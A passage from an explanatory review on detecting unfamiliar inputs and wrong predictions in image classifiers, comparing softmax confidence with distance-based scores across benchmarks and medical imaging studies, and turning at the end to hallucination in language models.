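It is hard to know which directions to keep. When Li and colleagues chose the directions that best revealed one of three collections of unfamiliar images, detection of the other two got worse. This is a problem for hospitals because they can't choose directions to suit a disease they have never seen.

The objection to density estimates also applies to nearest-neighbour distance, which roughly measures how dense the training data are around an input. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an input is unfamiliar depends on how common such inputs are among unfamiliar data, divided by how common they are among familiar data. A density estimate from the training data gives only the second quantity. Suppose a rare but known condition has a density of 0.1 in the familiar data and 0.01 in the unfamiliar data, while a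 region beside ordinary pneumonia has a density of 1 in the familiar data and 5 in the unfamiliar data. A density alarm will flag the rare condition first, although inputs beside the pneumonia cases are more likely to be unfamiliar, with a ratio of 5 rather than 0.1.

### Confident and unfamiliar, uncertain and familiar

Confidence fails on many of the same inputs because the network computes it from the embedding. In another small experiment, a network trained to tell cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

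A model's confidence can also be low on familiar images and high on unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label could be right. Li and colleagues found that models were unusually uncertain about these photographs, although they came from the same source as the training data. Confidence scores separated these ambiguous photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 60%. The models were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as they were about familiar images.

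They then tested 14 pretrained models on three collections of unfamiliar images. The average FPR@95 of softmax confidence was 66.5%, and three other scores computed from the models' outputs also averaged more than 60%.

The result on text was even worse. A language model had learned from sentences in many genres to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On sentence pairs taken from image captions, the FPR@95 was at least 95%, no better than a random score would give. However, the task is the same for both kinds of text, so the model may have judged many of the caption pairs correctly, and a user who cares about errors might not have wanted an alarm.

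### Attempts to repair the scores

Li and colleagues tried several common remedies, including measuring disagreement between models, as a deep ensemble does. They point out that disagreement shrinks as familiar training data accumulate, because fewer plausible models fit the data. With unlimited familiar data it would vanish, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. When they estimated the uncertainty in the final layer of a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, adding training data made detection of unfamiliar inputs worse, until it was close to that of a single model. Whole networks trained from different starting points may need more data before they agree, so the experiment probably overstates the problem for deep ensembles.

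Another remedy is to train the model to be uncertain about a collection of unfamiliar images. This improved detection of most classes the model had not been trained on, but it lowered accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by over 10%. In a hospital, a model trained this way could be better at flagging new diseases but less accurate on images from a new scanner.

Developers can also add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

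Larger models trained on more varied data help. Softmax confidence had an FPR@95 of 56% on the hardest images for the largest model tested, compared with 83% for a small network. But even for the largest model, the linear separator's error was over 5%.

### What the argument rules out

The dog experiment shows that a small distance is weak evidence that an input is familiar, but a large distance can still be useful. If a photograph of a cat lands far from every chest X-ray, that is a good reason to raise an alarm, regardless of what the network failed to learn about similar diseases. So the argument refutes the claim that one score can certify an input as safe, but a score could still catch some dangerous inputs while missing others.

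A deployer may also prefer to judge an alarm by the errors it catches, as Guérin and colleagues recommend. By that standard, failing to flag a scan from a new scanner is harmless if the prediction is right. Li and colleagues note that developers deliberately build models to give the same answer despite such changes, so it makes little sense to use changes in the output to detect them.

This reply doesn't help with the dogs, because the network has no label for "dog" and so every answer it gives is wrong. Judging a method by whether it flags the network's errors, rather than by whether it detects where an input came from, removes many of the apparent failures under covariate shift but hardly any under semantic shift.

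A developer could search for neighbours in the embeddings of a second network trained on much more varied images. Such a network would probably separate dogs from cats. However, the neighbours would show what the second network treats as similar, so they would no longer explain the classifier's prediction.

The examples may also reveal something the score misses. If the input is a picture of a dog, the nearest training images would mostly be cats, and almost anyone would notice the mismatch. As with the handwritten 8, though, they would notice only because they can recognise a dog.

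### Confidence as the standard to beat

If a program already knows the model's confidence, a distance score helps it catch errors only by adding information that the confidence lacks. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, ran the first large comparison of methods from the separate fields of error detection and OOD detection. They tested the methods on six image datasets with familiar images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes.

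No method beat softmax confidence across the whole range. The table shows some of the results for one type of network, a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. Each figure is the area under the risk-coverage curve, an average error rate, so lower is better.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| New varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
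| Noise, blur and other corruptions | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes, from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| New classes, house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Mahalanobis distance did better only on two of the three sets of new classes. On new varieties of known classes, such as an unfamiliar breed of a familiar animal, its error rate was more than twice as high. Distance responds to the new breed whether or not the model classifies the animal correctly. Before scoring the tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues removed the familiar images that the model had misclassified, so those results measure only how well a score separates new classes from correct predictions.

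They also found that rounding can make confidence look worse than it is. Computers usually store a number to about seven digits, so probabilities of 0.999999999 and 0.99999999999 both become exactly 1, and the two predictions can no longer be ranked by confidence. On CIFAR-10, storing more digits raised the AUROC of the transformer's confidence for detecting errors from 86% to 95%. Researchers who ignore this could easily conclude that distance detects errors better than confidence when the difference comes from rounding.

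Later work mostly agrees with Jaeger and colleagues. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods optimised for OOD detection did worse at detecting errors. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same network and found that softmax confidence is highly sensitive to whether a prediction is right. As the versions became more accurate, detection of unfamiliar images improved at first and then got worse. However, no score is best in every setting. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) reports that the ranking of scores changes with the dataset, the type of network and how it was trained.

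### The part of distance that confidence lacks

Shin and Kim, in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tried to work out why distance adds so little. A network's embedding might contain 768 numbers, whereas softmax confidence is one number. Around any input, a small change to the embedding affects the confidence in only one direction and has no immediate effect in the other 767. A distance can detect changes in all 768, so you might expect it to add a lot.

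One study found that distance scores mostly measure how well an input fits one class and not the others, which confidence already reflects. For example, comparing an input only with training images of its predicted class, instead of with all training images, raised the AUROC for detecting errors by 5.6 percentage points when distance was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when distance was combined with confidence.

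Their own method, Canary, tries to isolate the rest. It has four steps:

1. Using the training images that the model classifies correctly, find the 512 directions in which their embeddings vary most. Remove these directions from every embedding. What is left is called the residual.
2. Measure the distance from the new input's residual to the hundredth-nearest residual in its predicted class.
3. Convert the distance and the confidence to percentiles, using validation images that the model classified correctly. A distance percentile of 0.02 means that only 2% of those images had a larger distance. A confidence percentile of 0.30 means that 30% had the same confidence or lower.
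4. Take the logarithm of each percentile and add them, with a weight for confidence that validation data determine.

Suppose the weight is 0.8 for confidence and 0.2 for distance. An input with percentiles of 0.30 for confidence and 0.02 for distance scores 0.8 × ln 0.30 + 0.2 × ln 0.02 = −1.75. A second input, with percentiles of 0.15 and 0.60, scores −1.62. The second prediction gets a slightly higher trust score, even though the model was less confident in it, because the first input is so unusual for its predicted class.

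Shin and Kim tested five ImageNet networks, each under 77 conditions. Seventy-five were artificial corruptions (15 types at five strengths). The other two were a collection of difficult photographs and a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting errors with three of the networks.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
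| Softmax confidence | 85.37% | 85.31% | 83.18% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.31% | 80.70% | 77.56% |
| *k*-nearest-neighbour distance | 49.39% | 52.51% | 68.37% |
| Trust Score | 82.62% | 83.57% | 80.73% |
| Canary | 85.45% | 85.76% | 84.06% |

Canary matched or improved on confidence in 382 of the 385 combinations of network and condition by the paper's main measure, the excess area under the risk-coverage curve. It did so in 379 by AUROC, where its worst loss was 0.02 percentage points. The gains were reliable but small. Averaged over the conditions, the AUROC gains ranged from 0.08 to 0.88 percentage points across the five networks. Out of 10,000 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction, Canary would put between 8 and 88 more in the correct order than confidence would.

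The gains were largest where confidence was least reliable. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for EfficientNet-B4 on the renditions. Shin and Kim also compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final stage of training. The version with less reliable confidence gained 0.42 points, and the other gained 0.08. Before deploying the method, a developer could therefore use familiar validation data to estimate roughly how much it will help.

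The design of the test explains part of the low figures for nearest-neighbour distance, so they are weaker evidence against example-based warnings than they seem. Shin and Kim calculated the AUROC separately within each condition. If heavy blur moves every image equally far from the training data, detecting the blur does not raise the AUROC, which measures only how well the distance separates right from wrong predictions among the blurred images. In a hospital, clear and blurred scans would arrive together, and the model would presumably make more mistakes on the blurred ones, so a distance that flagged the blur would catch some of those mistakes. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) calls for tests that mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs in this way.

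The Trust Score shows how uneven the benefits of distance can be. With ConvNeXt-B on the difficult photographs, it reached an AUROC of 73.4%, ahead of confidence (69.8%) and Canary (71.2%). But in the worst of the 385 cases it was 13 points behind confidence, so a developer who tested it only on the difficult photographs would have been misled.

### How much the residual matters

*CORE* (2026) similarly divides the embedding into a confidence part and a remaining part to detect unfamiliar inputs. It also describes another weakness of neighbour searches in high-dimensional embeddings, called hubness, in which a few training items become the nearest neighbours of a huge number of inputs. This can make unfamiliar inputs look close to the training data. *VOLTA* (2026) mentions an earlier finding that Mahalanobis distance detects anomalies using information that is not useful for classification.

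However, one of Shin and Kim's own checks suggests that removing the 512 directions is not essential. When they varied the number of directions from none to about nine tenths of the embedding, the AUROC of the combined score changed by at most 0.21 percentage points. They explain that combining the scores cancels out the redundant part anyway. For Swin-B, where Canary gained 0.79 points on average, the change was under 0.1 points. So most of that gain was available from an ordinary distance to the predicted class, combined carefully with confidence. (For ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, the total gain was only about 0.1 points, so the number of directions could still matter.)

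This helps example-based explanations. Neighbours in the residual might resemble the input in ways that have little to do with its diagnosis, such as background or image texture, and would be confusing to show. Example-based explanations usually show neighbours from the predicted class in the full embedding, and a program could use those same neighbours to compute the score.

Shin and Kim acknowledge that Canary can't detect an input that looks entirely typical of the wrong class, the same limitation that Li and colleagues found. Canary's main tests also leave out classes the model was never taught, so they provide no evidence about cases like the dog among the cats.

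### Coverage at a guaranteed error rate

AUROC doesn't show how many predictions a hospital can accept. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) measured this directly for one network trained on CIFAR-10, which was wrong on 708 of 10,000 familiar test images. It compared softmax confidence, entropy (how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes), distance to the average embedding of the predicted class, and combinations of these. The combinations were learned from 1,000 labelled images using logistic regression, a simple statistical model.

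The program uses a separate set of labelled calibration images to calculate, for each threshold, an upper bound on the true error rate among accepted predictions. It then picks the threshold that accepts the most images with a bound no higher than the target. With a small calibration set, the bound is high even if there are few errors. A hospital testing a single threshold would need 59 accepted images without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. Gogulapati tested 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size and wanted all the bounds to hold at once, which raises the requirement to 171 images without an error.

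The table shows the results for a target of 5%.

| Score | AUROC for errors | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted | Share accepted, 1,000 calibration images | Share accepted, 250 calibration images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 92.3% | 8 | 84.8% | 70.8% |
| Entropy | 92.3% | 8 | 84.8% | 70.8% |
| Distance | 82.2% | 48 | 62.0% | none |
| All three combined | 88.1% | 34 | 80.6% | none |

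Adding distance to entropy made the result worse. With 1,000 calibration images, the combined score accepted about 4% fewer of the test images than entropy alone. With 250, no threshold met the target, so the program would have passed every image to a human. The bounds were conservative, since the actual error rate among accepted images was only about 2% for each score with 1,000 calibration images.

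Gogulapati suggests that adding distance can hurt because most correct predictions have confidences very close to 1, where tiny differences still help indicate which predictions are likely to be wrong. Adding a noisy distance on a comparable scale changes the order of these closely ranked predictions. The error counts fit that explanation. The combined score let through four times as many errors as entropy among the 5,000 most trusted predictions, but nearly the same number among the 9,000 most trusted (286 against 281).

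Canary avoids most of this damage by converting both scores to percentiles, which spreads out the crowded confidences, and by choosing the weight on confidence according to how well the combined score ranks predictions. Logistic regression is instead fitted to predict the probability of an error accurately, which is a slightly different goal. Canary's weight on confidence was 0.95 for two of its five main networks and 0.7 or 0.8 for the others.

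The result is narrow because Gogulapati trained one network once, on one dataset, and measured distance only to a class average. Nearest-neighbour distance or the Trust Score might have done better. ShiftGuard also includes no shifted images, so it tested distance where confidence already works well and distance had little to add.

### When confidence itself is misleading

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) examines whether a prediction survives small changes to the image, such as a slight rotation or blur. The paper proves that a change can flip the prediction only if the gap between the model's two highest raw scores is small compared with how far the change moves the scores. Softmax confidence already reflects that gap. On clean images, the consistency score detected errors less well than softmax confidence in every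 model family tested.

Consistency was more useful when something had distorted the confidence. On images with added noise, it did better than the gap between the top two scores. It also separated ordinary images from ones that an attacker had subtly altered to fool the model, with an AUROC of 83%. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of only 37% because the altered images got higher confidences than the originals. A distance to training examples would also add the most when confidence is distorted. But the advantage under noise did not carry over to other kinds of shift, so a developer who tunes a second signal on one scanner's faults has little assurance that it will help with another's.

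## Medical imaging: unfamiliar scans and wrong diagnoses

On everyday photographs, few methods pick out errors better than softmax confidence, and distance to the training data adds little. But when *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 methods for detecting unfamiliar images on 14 medical datasets, softmax confidence did barely better than guessing, while several distance scores did much better.

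The researchers trained three networks. The first sorts small crops from tissue slides into dividing cells, cells that only look as if they are dividing, and everything else. The second identifies the instrument in video frames from gallbladder operations. The third distinguishes brain MRI scans of healthy people from those of people with Alzheimer's disease. They then gave each network images from other sources. Some differed only in appearance, such as frames clouded by smoke. The near-OOD images included other types of tumour, other surgical instruments and brains damaged by strokes. The far-OOD images included cervical cells, eye operations and hearts.

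The table gives the AUROC for separating near-OOD images from familiar ones. ViM combines the network's class scores with the part of the embedding that lies in directions where the training data hardly vary.

| Score | Tissue slides | Surgery | Brain MRI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 53.2% |
| *k*-nearest-neighbour distance | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% | 71.6% |
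| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% | 78.6% |
| ViM | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance, many layers | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 96.1% |

Nearest-neighbour distance is nearly perfect on MRI but close to guessing on surgery, and its average of 71.6% doesn't represent its performance on any of the three tasks. A hospital would therefore learn little from the average about how the alarm would behave on its own scans.

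Gutbrod and colleagues suggest two reasons why distances work better here than on photographs. First, medical images vary less. The standard deviation of pixel brightness is about 0.15 on the slides and surgical frames, compared with 0.23 on ImageNet. Second, medical networks usually have only a few classes. Both might lead to tighter groups of training embeddings, though they leave the question open.

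Another study ranked the methods differently, so the explanation can't apply to all medical images. In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*, Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025) used a network that names the organ in small CT images. Softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 85.5%, while Mahalanobis distance reached only 64.7%. Their method, which trains a second network to estimate the density of familiar embeddings, reached 93.8%.

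### The surgical grasper

The surgery network shows that confidence and neighbours can both fail to reveal an unfamiliar instrument. When it labelled the instrument in a familiar frame as a grasper, its mean confidence was 79%. Gutbrod and colleagues also gave it frames from robotic kidney operations on pigs, with instruments it had never seen. It labelled many of these as graspers too, with a mean confidence of 94%. Most of the new frames had embeddings close to those of the training graspers. The researchers suspect that the network had come to use "grasper" for any instrument that did not clearly belong to another class.

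On these frames, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 35% and nearest-neighbour distance 41%, so by both measures the robotic instruments tended to look more familiar than the real test frames. A nearest-neighbour explanation would presumably have shown graspers. But Mahalanobis distance, which used the same network layer, reached 95%.

A simplified example shows how that could happen. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and among the training graspers the first has a standard deviation of 3 and the second 0.1. A robotic instrument at (5, 1) is a distance of 1 from its nearest grasper, at (5, 0). A familiar frame at (8, 0), where training graspers are sparse, is 1.5 from its nearest grasper, at (6.5, 0), so it looks more unusual by this measure. But by Mahalanobis distance the robotic instrument is extremely unusual, because its second number is ten standard deviations from the mean.

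A program could therefore display the nearest neighbours as examples and base its warning on the Mahalanobis distance, with little extra computation.

### Smoke in the operating field

Nearest-neighbour distance did even worse on smoky frames from the gallbladder operations, with an AUROC of 24% for medium smoke and 44% for heavy smoke. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that the smoke often drifts across parts of the image that contain no instrument, and a network trained to identify instruments makes little use of those parts.

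That could explain an AUROC near 50%, but not one of 24%, which means that smoky frames usually looked more familiar than clear ones. How the researchers divided the videos may explain the rest. All the clear test frames come from one operation that the network did not see in training. The smoky frames come from five operations, four of which also supplied clear frames for training. A smoky frame may therefore closely resemble a training frame from a moment earlier in the same operation, whereas a clear test frame has no such match.

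If so, the distance responded more strongly to the operation than to the smoke. This is harmless when the network still gives the right answer, as it plausibly does in medium smoke, which is defined as leaving the instrument clearly visible. But the alarm still failed in heavy smoke, where the instrument is not clearly visible.

### A new scanner or a new disease

The multi-layer Mahalanobis distance, which adds up distances from every layer of the network, has by far the best average. However, it had an advantage because Gutbrod and colleagues fitted the weight of each layer using both familiar and unfamiliar images, and the unfamiliar ones came from a separate portion of the same outside datasets as the test images. A hospital might be able to collect sample images from a scanner it plans to buy, but it can't collect them for a disease that nobody has thought of.

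The results on tissue slides suggest what the method had learned to detect. Seven groups of slides show tumour types that were missing from the training data. Five of these groups also differ from the training slides in scanner or staining, and the method's AUROC on those five was about 99% or higher. The other two came from the same laboratory as the training slides, with the same scanner and stain.

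| What differs from the training slides | Mahalanobis, many layers | *k*-nearest-neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour type and appearance (five groups) | 99.0–99.7% | 57.8–70.4% |
| Tumour type only, first group | 71.5% | 63.3% |
| Tumour type only, second group | 73.8% | 50.6% |

The early layers of a network respond to edges and colours, which change with the scanner. Using these layers makes the score much better at detecting a new scanner but only somewhat better at detecting a new tumour.

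The MRI results have a similar problem. Nearest-neighbour distance detected strokes with an AUROC of 96.3% and large brain tumours with 96.7%, but it also reached 97.6% on scans of healthy people and Alzheimer's patients from a scanner withheld from training. A hospital that installed that scanner would get a warning on most of its ordinary scans. The stroke and tumour scans came from other collections with their own scanners, so it is unclear how much the disease contributed to their detection.

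The benchmark doesn't show whether those warnings would be useful, because it doesn't count how many diagnoses the network gets wrong on the new scanner.

Softmax confidence could not replace nearest-neighbour distance as a way to detect unfamiliar scans. The MRI network was trained on T1-weighted scans, and the researchers also tested it on T2-weighted scans, which use different settings and make the same tissues look quite different. Nearest-neighbour distance separated the two types perfectly. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 19%, meaning the network was usually more confident on the T2-weighted scans, which were not in its training data.

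### False alarms in a thousand scans

Unfamiliar scans are usually rare, so even an alarm with a respectable AUROC can produce mostly false warnings. Estimating how many are false requires knowing exactly what FPR@95 measures, because researchers use the name for two different things.

Sun and colleagues set their threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, then counted the unfamiliar ones it also accepted. Gutbrod and colleagues describe their measure in similar words, but their figures give the share of *familiar* images that the alarm flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The MRI results show this, because the test has 181 familiar scans and every reported value corresponds to a whole number of them (11.05%, for instance, is 20 scans), even though the unfamiliar datasets vary in size. Lotfi and colleagues, who built on the same software, define the measure the same way as Gutbrod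 and colleagues' figures.

Suppose 20 of a hospital's 1,000 scans are unfamiliar, and the hospital sets its threshold to flag 19 of them. The table shows the average near-OOD results applied to the 980 familiar scans.

| Score | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 899 | 2% |
| *k*-nearest-neighbour distance | 614 | 3% |
| ViM | 478 | 4% |
| Mahalanobis distance, many layers | 117 | 14% |

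Flagging every scan would be right 2% of the time, and flagging by softmax confidence is barely more accurate. Nearest-neighbour distance would send almost two thirds of the familiar scans to a human to catch 19 unfamiliar ones. On MRI alone, it would raise only about 107 false alarms, which a department might tolerate if checking each scan takes a few seconds.

Catching 19 of 20 unfamiliar images is a demanding target, and a hospital that accepted a lower one would get fewer false alarms. Results at a single threshold can also be unstable. In the study by Lotfi and colleagues, softmax confidence flagged 100% of the familiar images at this target, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 44% to 100%. Rounding is a likely cause. If the computer rounds the confidence to exactly 1 for slightly more than 5% of the unfamiliar images, catching 95% of them requires flagging every image.

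### Pathology slides

Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, instead set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar slides. Every method then raises 49 false alarms among 980 familiar slides, but the methods differ in how many of the 20 unfamiliar slides they detect.

The familiar slides show the two most common types of lung cancer. The researchers turned each slide into an embedding with a foundation model, a large network that others had trained on many slides and their written descriptions. Their method, ZIO, stores one prototype for each cancer. Each prototype gives equal weight to the embedding of one example slide and the average embedding of phrases that name the disease. A new slide's score is its similarity to the closer prototype.

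The table uses the average results on six sets of unfamiliar slides. Five show cancers of the pancreas, brain, colon or breast, and the sixth has a different kind of stain.

| Score | Unfamiliar slides caught, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| *k*-nearest-neighbour distance | 3 |
| Softmax confidence | 4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 12 |
| One example slide per cancer, no text | 15 |
| ZIO | 18 |

With ZIO, 18 of 67 alarms would be right, or about 27%.

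The fourth row matters most for example-based explanations. The method there compares a slide with one stored example of each cancer, so it is a nearest-neighbour search over two slides. It caught 15 unfamiliar slides, while the standard nearest-neighbour method, which searches a whole training set, caught 3.

The difference probably comes from the embeddings. ZIO and the two-slide library use the foundation model's embeddings directly, but Kahya and colleagues applied the rival methods to a classifier they had trained on those embeddings to tell the two lung cancers apart. That training may have discarded what distinguishes a lung tumour from a pancreatic one. If so, nearest neighbours scored low more because of the embeddings searched than because of the method itself. But neighbours found in the foundation model's embeddings would not explain the lung cancer classifier's prediction.

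With a library of two slides, performance also depends heavily on which slides are chosen. Kahya and colleagues repeated the test with 30 random choices. For pancreatic cancer, using the example slides alone gave an average AUROC of 94.0%, with a standard deviation of 7.2 percentage points. Adding the text raised the average to 96.6% and cut the standard deviation to 2.2 points.

The hardest test used 115 slides of rare lung cancers, which a classifier that can only choose between the two common types must misclassify. ZIO reached an AUROC of 87%, against 80% for Mahalanobis distance. It did better on non-cancerous lung conditions that can be mistaken for cancer (97%, against 82% for the best other method shown). In both tests, though, the unfamiliar and familiar slides came from different collections, so differences in preparation could have made the unfamiliar ones easier to detect. The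 result for pancreatic cancer is more convincing in this respect because those slides came from the same research consortium as the familiar lung slides.

### Wrong diagnoses on familiar scans

A method that detects unfamiliar scans doesn't catch the errors a network makes on ordinary ones. In 2022, Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine scores for detecting these errors, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and the Trust Score. They used six datasets, covering colon tissue, kidney cells, CT images of organs, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina.

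None of the nine scores consistently beat softmax confidence. Bernhardt and colleagues got the same result with two other network designs, on which they tested only the scores that did not need special training. Deep ensembles were somewhat more accurate (on kidney cells, accuracy rose from 66% to 68%), but they were not consistently better at identifying their own wrong diagnoses. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers trained every network with dropout, including those for the softmax baseline. In some earlier studies the baseline network had no dropout, so part of the advantage credited to a score could have come from dropout.

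Softmax confidence is a strong baseline for detecting wrong diagnoses, separating them from right ones with an AUROC above 75% on every dataset. But it doesn't flag errors reliably. When the researchers set the threshold so that 20% of right diagnoses would go to a human, it still missed a large share of the errors on most datasets.

The Trust Score is the only one of the nine methods that looks up individual training cases. It worked well on four datasets and badly on two, one of kidney cells and one for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. Bernhardt and colleagues plotted the embeddings and saw that the classes were less clearly separated in those two.

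Overlap would hurt a score based on the ratio of two distances because it makes those distances similar. If scans with and without pneumonia are mixed together, the nearest training scans of each kind might be at distances of 1.00 and 1.05. The score is then 1.05 or 0.95, depending on the prediction, and a slightly different set of training scans could have changed which kind was closer. Almost every scan then scores close to 1, whether or not the diagnosis is right. Softmax confidence suffers less because the network fits its boundary to the whole training set, so no single scan has much effect.

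The displayed neighbours would have the same weakness. If the neighbours shown for most of the department's scans include cases both with and without pneumonia, seeing a mixture does little to identify which diagnoses are wrong.

### Errors at a new hospital

The six datasets mostly contain test images from the same source as the training images. Chapagai and colleagues tested error detection when a model is moved to another hospital, using a method that would suit any proposed warning score. They used half of the NIH test patients to fit an error detector, a simple formula that combines several signals, then applied it unchanged to the remaining NIH patients and to the scans from Stanford and Hanoi. Each of their two networks made 303,768 decisions, one for every combination of scan and finding.

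Confidence was the most reliable signal, though not a strong one. It separated right from wrong among the findings that the networks reported as present with an AUROC of 61 to 69%, depending on the network and the hospital. It detected missed findings better, with an AUROC of 70 to 84%. Even the lower AUROCs have some practical value because errors, unlike unfamiliar scans, were common. Between 47% and 66% of the reported findings were wrong, and keeping only the more confident half lowered this error rate by 6 to 14 percentage points at every hospital.

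Chapagai and colleagues wanted to test a signal from saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. They measured how strongly the heat was concentrated on the chest. If the chest fills 60% of the image and receives 90% of the heat, the concentration is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. A low value might mean that the network relied on something irrelevant, such as a text marker in the corner.

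Adding this signal to confidence never meaningfully improved the AUROC, and the study rules out a gain of more than about one percentage point at any hospital. In Hanoi, it lowered the AUROC of one network's detector by 2.3 points. The formula gave concentration a negative weight because, at the NIH, predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong after accounting for confidence. In Hanoi, this relationship was reversed. Chapagai and colleagues think much of the reversal came from the mix of findings, since some diseases naturally produce more concentrated maps and the diseases and errors differed between hospitals.

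The experiment did not include distances to training cases, but they could have the same problem. Suppose that at the training hospital, errors tend to lie far from the training data because they involve rare findings. A detector fitted there would learn to treat distance as a sign of error. At the next hospital, a different scanner might move the clearest scans furthest from the training data, and the detector would then flag the predictions most likely to be right. Refitting the formula with local labels would remove the reversed weight, but in Hanoi the heatmaps still gave no clear improvement after refitting.

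If a hospital does have local labels, it may do better to use them first to re-tune the network's own cut-offs, as Chapagai and colleagues recommend. With its original cut-off, DenseNet-121 missed almost all the edema at Stanford.

### When the training data cannot be shared

A warning score is only useful if the hospital can compute it, and many of these scores need something from the training data.

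| What the hospital wants | What it needs besides the model |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | nothing |
| Mahalanobis distance | the average embedding of each class and one covariance matrix |
| *k*-nearest-neighbour distance | the training embeddings, or a sample of them |
| Trust Score or agreement between neighbours | the embeddings and their labels |
| Neighbours to show a doctor | the training images |

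Embeddings are small enough to share easily. For 100,000 scans with 1,024 numbers each, they take up about 400 megabytes, and the covariance matrix takes up about 4 megabytes. But Wagner, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *DIsoN*, argue that privacy, law and commercial secrecy often prevent a developer from sharing even the embeddings. They propose a way to compare a new scan with the original training images without moving either.

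Their idea is to measure how hard it is to tell the new scan apart from the training images. The developer and the hospital jointly train a small classifier for this one scan:

1. The developer takes the diagnostic network, replaces its final stage with one that answers "is this the new scan?", and sends the hospital a copy.
2. The developer trains its copy on the training images, where the answer is always no. The hospital trains its copy on the new scan, where the answer is always yes.
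3. The hospital sends back its updated parameters, and the developer averages the two copies, with a weight of 0.8 on its own and 0.2 on the hospital's.
4. They repeat this until the averaged network reliably recognises the new scan and correctly answers no for at least 85% of the training images.

The score is the number of rounds. A scan showing a pacemaker should take few rounds to separate if no training image has one, while a typical scan should take many because it resembles thousands of others. To stop the network from memorising the scan, the method randomly crops, rotates or flips the images on both sides during training. Without this step, the AUROC on skin photographs fell by almost 14 percentage points, because familiar images became nearly as quick to separate as unfamiliar ones.

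Wagner and colleagues first tested the method on images with objects missing from the training data. The AUROC was 84% for pacemakers on chest X-rays, 88% for rulers in skin photographs and 67% for text on breast ultrasound images. The average was 79.5%, compared with 74.0% for the next best method and 59.7% for softmax confidence. Comparing each image only with training images of the class the network had predicted reduced false alarms from 67% to 56% of familiar images, at a threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

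They also used the tissue slides from Gutbrod and colleagues' benchmark. The average AUROC on other types of tumour was 69.0%, compared with 64.5% for the next best method. It was only about 60% on the two types whose slides came from the same laboratory and scanner as the training slides. Access to the original training images therefore didn't solve the hardest problem, which is distinguishing a new disease when nothing else about the image has changed.

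The study didn't test nearest-neighbour distance, since that needs the embeddings. So it doesn't show whether exchanging parameters works better than a simple search would if the developer could share the embeddings. Exchanging parameters is certainly slower. Each scan takes between 40 seconds and 4 minutes, so 1,000 scans would take one machine 11 to 67 hours. The hospital also has to send out parameters that it trained on a single patient's scan, which would probably need its own privacy review.

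The method produces a number but no examples. The developer could look up the most similar training images, but showing them to the hospital would break the rule that made the method necessary. Prototypes that a program gathers after deployment avoid this problem, but no doctor has confirmed their labels.

A hospital could instead use the network's embeddings to search its own archive of confirmed cases. The examples would be patients whose records its doctors may consult. However, the distance to the nearest example would no longer measure how familiar a scan is to the network. Once the archive holds enough scans from a new scanner, the next scan from that scanner will have close neighbours, even though the network never trained on any of them. To compensate, the program could also run the network on the archived scans and show how often it was right on those closest to the new one. That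 would be more direct evidence of competence than the distance to any training image.

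## Language models: has the model seen text like this before?

The supplier of a hospital's scan classifier can list every scan used to train it, but large language models are trained on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and most developers don't publish this data. A language model can also answer in any words, instead of choosing from a dozen findings. Its most important failure is hallucination, a fluent but false answer.

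"Unlike the training data" is harder to define for language models. A lot of what people type is new in its exact wording. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) searched a collection of 1.3 trillion tokens for the five-token sequences in a standard set of questions and found that 44% of them never occurred. But hardly anything people type is new in language and subject matter. A question about an obscure poet's birthplace looks much like a question about Dante's, even though the model may never have learned where the obscure poet was born.

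Researchers have tried two signals of familiarity. One is how often phrases from the question or answer occur in the training text. The other is how far the model's internal representation of a text is from its representations of known text.

### Facts that are rare in the training text

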